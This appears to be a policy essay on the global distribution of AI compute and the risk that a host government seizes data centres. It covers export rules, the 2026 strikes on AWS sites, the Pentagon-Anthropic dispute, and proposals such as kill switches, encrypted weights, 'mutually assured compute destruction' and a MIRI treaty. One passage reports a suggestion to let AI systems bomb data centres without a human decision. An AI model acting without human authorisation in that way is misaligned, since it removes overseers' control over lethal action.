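The Biden administration wanted above all to prevent frontier training from moving abroad. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "we do not offshore this critical technology". National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in the United States and closely allied countries. Companies authorised under the rule needed special permission to train the most advanced closed models anywhere else. The administration also wanted to stop chips from leaking to China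 through third countries. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* inferred that it also wanted to make other countries depend on American AI infrastructure.

The rule required companies to have procedures to "address and prevent seizure of chips", and every site needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. These measures might stop thieves, but they would not stop the host country's army, as the 1946 atomic plan recognised about United Nations guards. The 7 per cent ceiling would have limited the loss. A host outside the allied group that seized every American-owned data centre on its territory would have gained at most 7 per cent of the computing capacity those companies owned.

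The 50 per cent floor was much less demanding. If American companies own nearly all of the compute in the United States, then at least about three quarters of their total is at home, even if they also own everything elsewhere. The rule would therefore have let the American share fall a long way, as long as most of the displaced capacity went to close allies.

BIS never enforced the ratios. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS did not formally remove most of the text until 19 November 2026.

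The November rule mainly concerns who uses the chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre abroad if they know that it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The rule narrows the gap that Anthropic had complained about. BIS had held since 2009 that its controls did not cover renting out computing capacity, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a guide from the law firm Wiley.

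Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not if the buyer is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States. None of these provisions limits how much of its compute an American company may place abroad.

The government's policy towards the Gulf had changed much earlier. In May 2025, the same month that it dropped the ratios, the Trump administration announced AI agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Egan reports that the Emirati agreement included the 5 GW campus planned for Abu Dhabi and the import of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, while the Saudi agreement involved more than $80 billion of investment between American and Saudi companies. The Diffusion Rule had set a basic cap of 50,000 chips for a country outside the allied group, although authorised companies could import more under separate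 allowances. If the Emirati chips were B200s, each year's imports would equal about 1.3 million H100e, or some 2.5 per cent of today's world total.

### The security case against overseas sites

The agreements worried people who think frontier data centres are safer in the United States. Brookings describes four dangers that companies overlook when they choose sites on ordinary commercial grounds: theft and sabotage, foreign jurisdiction, dependency and physical exposure.

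A frontier data centre holds valuable chips, software and model weights in one place. Foreign intelligence services or disloyal staff could steal the weights, damage the equipment or gain covert access to the AI systems. Brookings is most concerned about theft that would help China catch up.

Even close allies have their own courts, intelligence services and rules on where data must stay, and these can conflict with American interests when computing capacity is in their jurisdiction. The United States could also come to depend on foreign capacity, though this happens more slowly. Brookings compares this dependency, with reservations, to the American reliance on chip factories in Taiwan. If large training clusters were concentrated in a foreign country and would take years to replace, the United States might have to commit to defending them.

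Physical exposure differs from jurisdiction and dependency because no agreement with the host country can remove it. A government can promise not to interfere with a data centre, but it can't guarantee that nobody else will attack it. Reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defences are expensive and may still fail against repeated swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

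Brookings thinks that whether American companies should build at home or abroad depends on the work a site does, who runs it and how closely the host's aims match American ones. Building at home has problems too. Grid connections can take years, some American counties have already suspended data centre construction, and legislators in several states are trying to do the same statewide.

### The strikes of 1 March 2026

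Iran's drone strikes on 1 March 2026 showed how exposed data centres can be. Early that Sunday, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, drones hit two data centres in the Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Shortly afterwards, another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a building in the Emirates and caused "sparks and fire", according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*. On Monday, it confirmed the drone strikes.

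*Iran's revenge* (Chan, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the drones damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that the water used to put out fires did further harm. AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones so that the others can take over if one fails. The zones in a region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, and the strikes seriously impaired two of the three in the Emirates (Moho Amer, *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). The distance between zones protects customers against a local fire or power cut, but it was too small to protect them against a coordinated attack.

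The disruption affected banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS told customers to move their work to other regions and warned that recovery would be "prolonged". By late Tuesday, AWS was making progress in the Emirates. Chan described the disruption as localised and limited compared with earlier AWS software failures, which had caused outages around the world.

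Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military uses AWS, including to run an unclassified version of Claude, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its work. The attack was possibly the first on such facilities in wartime, according to the same article.

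The strikes are good evidence against putting frontier data centres within range of Iran. They are much weaker evidence against putting them in Norway or Australia, which are far beyond the reach of such drones. They also have little bearing on whether a host government would seize the chips, since a third country carried out the attack and neither host government tried to take them.

### Seizure by the United States

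Keeping most capacity in the United States leaves one government able to seize most of the world's AI compute. At today's shares, the US government would hold 74 per cent after a seizure. All other states would hold 26 per cent, including China's 10 per cent, which America's former partners could not count on. If China carried out a seizure instead, it would hold 10 per cent and other states would hold 90 per cent. Building more capacity in the United States to widen its lead over China also widens its lead over every other country.

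Defenders of the American lead can reply that American institutions would restrain the government. Anthropic bases its case on the difference between elected and authoritarian governments. Courts have stopped a seizure before. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. AI companies can go to court too, as Anthropic has done in its dispute with the government over military uses of its models. Ownership is also divided. The five largest American sites belong to, or run on chips owned by, five different companies, so a government would need to take over several powerful rivals at once and keep their engineers working.

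These restraints make an American seizure less likely, but they would not reduce how much compute the government held if it went ahead. The court ruled against the steel seizure because Congress had not authorized it, and Congress could authorize a seizure in a future emergency. Competition keeps any one company from controlling most of the compute, but all the companies are subject to the same government.

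Foreign governments have also seen how fast American policy can change. In its last week, one administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide limits on chips, and the next abandoned it four months later. Neither change involved a new act of Congress. Egan, who supports American leadership, thinks the rule showed other countries that Washington was willing and able to control their access to compute. Egan warns that traditional partners worried about this dependence may look for suppliers elsewhere.

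## The case for spreading capacity among allied countries

Some people want democracies to stay ahead of China in AI without the United States alone holding the lead. They would spread frontier AI compute among democratic countries so that no one government, including the American one, could take all of it. Some of them mainly want more data centres on allied soil and expect the United States to remain a good partner, while others plan for the possibility that the US government will seize compute.

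### Carnegie's argument for an allied build-out

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that the United States can't build the world's AI infrastructure alone. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, they cite the same slow grid connections and local opposition as Brookings, and add that foreign privacy laws require companies to do some work in the customer's country. They don't think the Gulf can make up the shortfall. The Gulf states generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with about 4,300 in the United States, and their governments have close ties to China.

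Allied countries could supply land, power and money. Canada has hydroelectricity, and Norway's state pension fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main investment fund. But these countries have very little AI computing capacity now. Europe's publicly known large AI data centres together appear to have less compute than one site in New Carlisle, Indiana.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues envision the coalition as a loose network with no founding treaty. Governments would speed up reviews of each other's investments and recognise each other's safety tests. They might also use export rules to steer chips towards member countries, as the Diffusion Rule tried to do, but negotiate those rules with allies first.

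A government that hosts data centres can tax them, inspect them and insist on local partners. The Carnegie paper also compares hosts to oil exporters, since a country with even a few per cent of world supply could do real damage by taking it offline. The threat is believable because a government can cut off a building's electricity without the owner's help. It could work well against a company that depended on those chips, but would be much weaker against a government that had just seized three quarters of the world's compute at home and could manage without the rest.

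Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose building compute faster than China, not restraining the United States. They find allied worries about American reliability understandable, but think American technology, capital and leadership remain indispensable. Their policy would leave other democracies with more compute after an American seizure, but only as a side effect.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

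Other writers take those worries more seriously, and their main evidence is the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February,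 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

Hegseth's ban threatened Anthropic's computing capacity as well as its sales. If the government had strictly enforced the ban, Amazon would have had to choose between its military customers and Anthropic, for which it built the New Carlisle data center.

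The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases, which have so far had different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had no authority to make other companies boycott it.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. The court weighed the needs of a military at war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the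 majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the retaliation claim. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, arguing that Lin had paid too little attention to the military's position when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

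Grimm argues in *Building liberal compute* that American AI companies should build in Europe because the US government failed to respect Anthropic's private property. The property claim is overstated, since the government took no chips, buildings or model weights. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, and it was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic days after announcing the ban. Data centres in Europe wouldn't have helped Anthropic much either, because the government applied pressure through federal contracts and other American companies, which it could have done wherever the chips were.

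The dispute is better evidence about how well American institutions restrain the government. Lin's first order came within a month, faster than the Supreme Court acted over the steel mills in 1952. But two courts disagreed about whether the government had retaliated, and one of the two designations has remained in effect since March. A government willing to threaten compulsion over a contract might well go further in an emergency.

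In the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. A government that seized both chips and weights might therefore be able to keep an existing model running without the developer's consent. Anyone who wants to be able to shut a model down remotely would have to build in that ability beforehand.

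### Forethought's plan for a joint project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out the most detailed plan for an allied distribution, and it includes such switches. The philosopher William MacAskill wrote the note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very powerful AI. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, at lower cost. MacAskill wants a group of democratic governments to develop it together, with a monopoly for at least a short time so that the group can slow down when necessary. He also wants to keep any single country from ending up in control of the result.

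MacAskill models his treaty on Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. Intelsat's permanent agreements took effect in 1973, and its members privatised it in 2001 under pressure from competitors, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. Like Intelsat, MacAskill's treaty would start as an interim arrangement, with a permanent one to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is a reasonable precedent for sharing costs and votes but a weaker one for preventing seizure, because a government that took over a satellite ground station would have gained very little.

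Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry depends on their companies, which gives them some bargaining power. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, only about twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The project would hire one or more AI companies and would pay for much larger training runs than would otherwise happen.

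Votes would follow equity, which the plan divides as follows:

- 52 per cent for the United States
- 15 per cent for the other eight founders together
- 10 per cent for all countries that keep to the rules on frontier training, whether or not they join
- 23 per cent for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, though only countries could vote

The United States would win every ordinary vote by itself. Forethought describes the core idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions, which makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. Those decisions include which values to build into the AI, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. Each would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine).

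If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and nobody could cast the votes attached to it, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent. That is enough for a two-thirds majority without any ally. The only remaining restraint would be the requirement for six founders, which means the United States would need five others, but the draft treaty at the end of the note omits this requirement.

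Voting rules would mean little if the United States could take the machines, so MacAskill adds physical protections. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, so some working sites would stay outside American control. The American share is this large because it makes the plan more attractive to Washington and because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in the other likely founding countries. MacAskill did not calculate what share would be decisive. The split would cover only the project's own data centres, and the United States would keep all the private ones on its soil.

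The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches that could disable the data centres, in case the United States took full control of the sites after the project had created AGI. A kill switch could deprive the seizing government of most of what it took, but only if someone used it before the host's engineers found and removed it. Shared access would also mean that a hacker or a hostile official in any of nine governments might be able to shut the project down. MacAskill suspects that Washington would refuse, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

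If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six founders, so the United States could seize the chips but would have no model to run on them. This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre ordinarily has to decrypt the weights in its own machines to run the model. The seizing government could also train a new model on the captured chips. The draft treaty provides for the even split of data centres but contains nothing about kill switches or encrypted weights.

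MacAskill offers all this tentatively, trying to be concrete enough for others to criticise even though that makes the note "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". MacAskill also acknowledges that much would have to change before Washington agreed. Allies could offer to share the cost, which MacAskill thinks could reach a trillion dollars for the largest training run by the end of the decade, and they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Such threats are far outside current politics, but MacAskill expects them to become more plausible if governments come to believe that AI is about to improve extremely fast.

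### Allied governments and American operators

Data centres in allied countries would balance an American seizure only if their governments opposed it. The other founders all cooperate closely with the United States on defence, and several rely on it for protection against China, Russia or North Korea. If Washington presented the seizure as an emergency measure against China, some of them might go along. If the eight other founders hosted equal parts of their half of the project's compute, and the four Five Eyes partners among them sided with Washington, those five countries would together hold three quarters of the total.

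MacAskill argues that the smaller democracies should form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, so that they can bargain as a group and act as a real check later. MacAskill also expects each member to demand safeguards, because each would fear domination by the others. This is plausible while governments are writing the rules, but less reassuring in a crisis where they fear China more than the United States.

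American companies might also run many of the allied sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a data centre built abroad by Microsoft remains largely foreign to its host country. The host doesn't automatically control the models there, and an AI system falls behind its competitors without updates from its developer. After a seizure at home, the US government could order American operators to withdraw their staff and spare parts from sites abroad. An allied country that owned its chips and had trained its own staff would get much more out of hosting the same share of capacity.

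### Europe's 15 per cent and hosting in return for access

A joint project needs American consent, but some writers have looked for steps that other democracies could take without a treaty. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future with AI, estimates that Europe has about 5 per cent of world AI compute and will have only slightly more in 2031 on current policy. In the scenario's more ambitious epilogue, Europe aims for 15 per cent, on the argument that foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut off a continent with a meaningful share. That target would also put Europe on course for a share closer to its quarter of the world economy.

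The forecast puts world AI capacity at about 370 GW in 2031, so a 15 per cent share for Europe would be about 56 GW. Existing European plans come to about 21 GW. Chip factories are already working close to their limit, so the additional chips for Europe would have to come from other buyers. Europe 2031 expects the American share to fall by about nine percentage points, which would still leave the United States with around 60 per cent. Europe would be better placed to survive a cut-off, but it would have far less capacity than the United States could seize.

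The 15 per cent figure is an ambition and isn't based on an estimate of what would deter Washington. It also applies to Europe as a single bloc, although under current policy France is forecast to have 37 per cent of European capacity in 2031, and Norway and Germany 9 per cent each.

Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?* addresses democracies such as the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Davidson expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, in American data centres, and fears that other countries will lose most of their power as a result. One proposed remedy is for these countries to host secure data centres for the leading AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their best models. Having sites abroad would also strengthen the companies' position against their own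 government.

Grimm makes a similar case for Europe. No European company needs enough compute to be the main tenant of a very large site, so Grimm wants governments to attract American companies. If several of them served European customers from data centers in Europe, the US government would find it harder to cut Europe off. More speculatively, Grimm suggests that European compute could be an "escape valve" for a company under pressure from the US government.

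The weak point of this bargain is that the company's government can forbid it to honour its guarantee of access. The host could then seize the data centre, which would give it chips but no new models. Access would be more secure if the contract also required the company to keep a copy of its current weights in the host country, though companies and the US government would resist that because the weights could be stolen.

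Hosts might also compete with each other. In a comment on Forethought's newsletter, one reader doubted that most middle powers could build data centres at scale, and another comment raised the question of whether they would remain a bloc or make separate deals with the United States. Separate deals seem more likely, since some countries have much more spare electricity to offer than others. Such deals would still move compute out of the United States, but each host would face Washington alone in a crisis. In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends a different form of leverage, in which each country specialises in a sector that AI needs to have real-world effects.

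### China's place in the allied plans

These plans give China little or no part in controlling the compute. MacAskill's plan offers it the most. China could buy equity, and Taiwan would not be a founder, partly to make it easier for China to join. Even without joining, China would receive some equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it would have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission. If it refused, it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

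But only founders would host the project's data centres or have access to its kill switches. For China, a cluster in Ontario would be little better than one in Texas, since both would belong to a bloc led by its main rival. If the founders broke their promise, China would have none of the project's compute and would have given up its own frontier training. MacAskill recognises that leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict, but presumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder.

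Davidson instead treats China as an alternative supplier, arguing that if the United States refused to share its best AI, the middle powers should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China in exchange for access to Chinese models. Having that alternative would make their threat believable, and the threat might win them better terms from Washington. But carrying it out would strengthen China's position and weaken the democracies' lead, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to protect.

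## The case for an arrangement between the United States and China

Spreading compute among American allies would not help China. If the United States moved half of its 74 per cent share to allies such as Canada and Japan, they would have much less to fear from an American seizure. But China would still have 10 per cent, while its main rival and countries that might side with that rival would hold up to 90 per cent.

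Some writers therefore want an arrangement that reassures the United States and China about each other. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in July 2026. It is a year-by-year story in which the two governments agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

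Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, said in an interview, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), that he fears the balance of power could shift so far towards the first country with superintelligence that the race leads to a world war. He wants a world where nobody can do anything that convinces a major power it is about to lose all its power. The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent.

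### Audited sites for existing chips

The deal would start by bringing existing chips under the two governments' control, as Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). (Alexander wrote some of the Plan A scenario's text but speaks only for himself.) Washington and Beijing would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would help to trace the others. According to the scenario, the two governments could find an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

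The chips would then go to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each side's auditors could inspect the other's machines. Sites that do AI research would publish their activity as it happened, while sites that serve customers would keep their users' data private. The first monitoring equipment would, by the proposal's estimate, cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

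Audits of this kind would reveal a seizure almost at once, but they wouldn't prevent one, because a government that expelled the auditors would still have the chips.

### New compute that the rival can destroy

The scenario addresses that problem only for compute built after the deal. It calls for construction to continue, partly because safer ways of running AI may need more chips. But if the deal failed, the race would resume with far more hardware than before. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 and might be only a month away in 2033.

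Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, estimates that each tenfold increase in world compute would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, about five times faster. In the scenario it examines, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. An explosion would therefore be about 25 (5²) times faster in 2033 than in 2030, and about 625 (5⁴) times faster in 2040. One that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

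The proposal would give each country the ability to destroy the other's new compute if the deal breaks down. It calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine, and suggests two ways to do it.

One is a kill switch. Each new American chip would need a regular code from China to keep working, and each new Chinese chip would need one from the United States. Either government could shut down the other's chips by withholding the code. In Forethought's plan for a joint project, allies would hold the kill switches, whereas here each country's main rival would hold them.

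The other is to build in third countries. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its own in Canada. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes a passage of the scenario in which the two governments chose the countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention". If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take the Chinese sites in Canada, and the Chinese would destroy their own chips before the troops arrived. The same would happen in Mongolia with the roles reversed.

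Kokotajlo prefers this to leaving the new chips at home, where a rival might have to fire missiles at a suburb of Washington to destroy them. He recommends using both methods, since someone might find a way round a kill switch. Placing a data centre abroad is a cruder safeguard but much harder to fake.

### What shares the plan gives each country

Davidson reports that the scenario assumes national shares of compute in 2040 that are far from equal. Some compute would also sit in "cold storage", out of the rival's reach, in amounts that match what each country had before the deal.

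| Share of AI compute | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted in December 2026 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Plan A in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Plan A's cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

The Plan A figures seem to count the compute that each country controls, wherever it is located, since nearly all the American data centres would be in Mongolia. The American share would fall by about half from the share hosted in the United States today, China's would double, and the rest of the world's would nearly triple.

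The plan doesn't need equal shares because its safeguard is the ability to destroy computing capacity, which works the same way against a 35 per cent share as against 20. But if both sides used it, the American lead over China would grow to 10 to 1, from less than 2 to 1. Kokotajlo intends something like this, since he wants a failed deal to return everyone to where they started, which would leave China about as exposed as it is now.

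While the deal lasts, neither government would gain much by seizing the computing capacity on its own territory, because nearly all the capacity worth taking would be abroad. If world capacity grows ten-thousandfold by 2040, a stock equal to the world's entire pre-deal supply would be about 0.01 per cent of the total.

This creates a different seizure risk. China would hold the codes for the American chips in Mongolia, so if Chinese troops arrived before the American staff had destroyed the chips, China could keep them running and would have captured up to 35 per cent of the world's compute. The kill switch protects only China, so the United States would have to rely on the staff on the site, who might have a few hours or less to destroy the chips. Chinese operators in Canada would face the same problem.

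### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

Another proposal would stop the race by halting most frontier development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a treaty led by the United States and China, which other countries would join or be pressed to join. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

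The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Governments would also restrict research into better training methods, because these could achieve more with the same chips.

To enforce this, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and gather them into monitored facilities. Nobody could keep more than about 16 H100e anywhere else. Seven of Nvidia's B200s would exceed that limit, and one standard rack of 72 would be eleven times the limit. Inspectors would have continuous physical access, at least until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips. They would first check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

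Scher and colleagues define the facilities by who can inspect them, and their outline of the treaty sets no quota for any country. If each government gathered its chips at home, the United States would still host about three quarters of the total. The outline acknowledges that the ways of catching secret violations "do not prevent overt violations", and a seizure would be an overt violation. The coalition would respond with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and then with other means of disrupting the project. The outline compares these other means to past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements, so they presumably include force.

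For China, this would mean attacking data centres on American soil, which Kokotajlo wants to avoid by building abroad. But a state that seized its facilities would gain less at first than under Plan A, because world compute would have grown less and it would have to restart research that had been frozen for years.

Plan A and the MIRI treaty would make seizure pointless by taking the seized chips out of use, whereas the 1946 plan would have left other nations with working plants of their own. Disabling chips can work even if one country hosts most of the world's supply, because disabled chips don't count towards a decisive share. But someone has to decide to disable them, and do it in time. Under balanced siting, the other states already have their own compute when the seizure happens and don't need to destroy anything.

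The two groups also disagree about how long a halt could last. According to hardlyworking1, the AI Futures Project thinks a full shutdown would plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another dangerous race. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), he says people who rely on AI to help make AI safe will probably reach wrong answers. He thinks attempting the plan might still help by producing evidence that persuades leaders to shut development down.

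### Unproven hardware and slow responses

Neither agreement can work unless each side can see what the other is doing, and much of the equipment for that doesn't exist yet. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the AI Futures Project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has either not started or is not on track. Yet the AI 2040 scenario goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

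Alexander is more hopeful and thinks the technology could be ready in one or two years. He and his co-authors accept that delays would make Plan A riskier and more expensive, but still prefer it to the present race. Thomas Larsen, another co-author, thinks building so much new compute is a good idea only if fast growth brings large benefits and both the monitoring and the destruction are reliable.

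Third-country siting depends less on new technology than kill switches do, since soldiers can occupy a data centre even if its kill switches don't work. But the soldiers need to know when to act, and Davidson argues that a delay of a few days could be too long because the intelligence explosion might be over by then. The cheating country might also have copied its best model out of the data centre, secretly disabled the kill switches, or flown in troops to defend the site. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres, which would slow the defenders but wouldn't prevent the model from being copied.

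### Whether anyone would destroy the compute

Davidson's greatest worry is that governments would have the means to destroy the compute but not use them. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side dares to fire first. Here the same fear could stop a government from enforcing the deal. If the United States broke it, China might leave the American data centres alone to save its own. The losses would go far beyond data centres, because each side would also have to destroy the other's chip factories and robot-run industry to stop the cheater from quickly rebuilding. Davidson thinks that by then this could be most of the physical economy. One fix he suggests is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the sites without waiting for a human decision, but few governments would accept that.

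Kokotajlo agrees that the cost of destruction would be enormous and says it should be, because governments would otherwise threaten it over tariffs. He reasons that a country that really feared being conquered would accept the cost. A country that refused must think the danger is fairly small, and the world would at least have had several slower years to prepare. This argument assumes that governments judge the danger correctly, and he says their failure to do so is his main concern.

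A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, explains why that judgement would be so hard. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts have to judge whether a new kind of AI research is dangerous, and they often disagree. This is a good objection to using destruction to police research, but a much weaker one to using it to answer a seizure. Everyone could see troops at a data centre and the expulsion of inspectors, so the other side would have fewer grounds for waiting.

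### Unequal stakes and unwilling hosts

An agreement that lets two countries do the same thing to each other may still favor one of them. In the essay's scenario, China decides that its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. It could then trigger the destruction on purpose and come out ahead. American leaders who foresaw this would refuse to sign. Chinese leaders might not want to leave so much power with an erratic American president.

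China might not think it needs a deal. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China is ahead in batteries, power plants, industrial robots and much else. One Plan A author replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign but the United States would have more, because the side that is behind gains most from a truce. This is fair, but it means the deal depends on one side knowing it is behind while the other is still willing to give up its lead.

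Davidson worries about the opposite, that Plan A would help China too much. China's share of compute would rise to 20 per cent, and American developers would have to publish their methods. If the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed anything, China would be much better placed to win than it is now. Even so, Davidson thinks the plan would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by more than it would raise the risk of Chinese domination.

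The essay mainly criticizes the scenario for having no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode a Chinese company finds a promising but risky method, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. The author who replied defended this as better than the present situation and invited critics to suggest a better structure.

The third countries also have their own interests. China would build in Canada because it is a soft target for the United States, but one critic quoted by Mowshowitz can't see Canadian voters allowing thousands of data centres for that reason. Mowshowitz doesn't think this is an especially hard problem if the money is good enough. Kokotajlo would choose another country if Canada refused. He expects several to volunteer, because a host could ask for part-ownership and would be able to destroy the chips itself. As the host of most US compute,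 Mongolia, which borders only China and Russia, would therefore have a say in whether the United States kept it.

The scheme also gets harder as more countries acquire large amounts of compute. In the scenario, countries other than the United States and China hold 45 per cent by 2040. Davidson asks where Europe's data centres would go. If some were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach, and China and Europe could act together against the United States.

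### Cheating with hidden chips

The 1.5 per cent of chips that the two governments might fail to find could matter a great deal. Alexander uses the figure both for all existing chips and for China's alone. At today's totals, 1.5 per cent of China's compute is about 75,000 H100e, a little less than Huawei's site at Horinger, while 1.5 per cent of the world's is about 750,000 H100e, half the size of Colossus 2. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had already brought nearly that larger amount into China by the end of 2025, so it is safer to plan for the larger figure.

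Alexander reports that the authors calculated a secret project with the missing chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. They imagined in detail a project hidden beneath a Chinese hydroelectric station and put its chance of staying secret and winning at less than 10 per cent. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence quickly should be even more afraid of the present race, in which companies have far more chips.

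One reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that if the agreement slows the United States down, China gains from signing it and cheating, even if its secret project fails. The objection has some weight, but the reader overlooks that China would have to slow its open projects too.

Davidson's alternative is to ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the arrangement broke down, the result would be much less dangerous, because nobody would have a huge stock of idle chips to use in a race. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", though he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. The ban would also keep the distribution of compute roughly as it was when the ban began. If governments adopted it today, three quarters of the world's AI compute would stay in the United States.

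## What a host state would gain by seizure, and what share would be decisive

None of these proposals calculates how much of the world's AI compute a state could seize before the seizure became decisive. The calculation takes only a little arithmetic, but it requires a judgement about how large a lead a seizing state could safely have over its opponents.

### A ceiling on the hosted share

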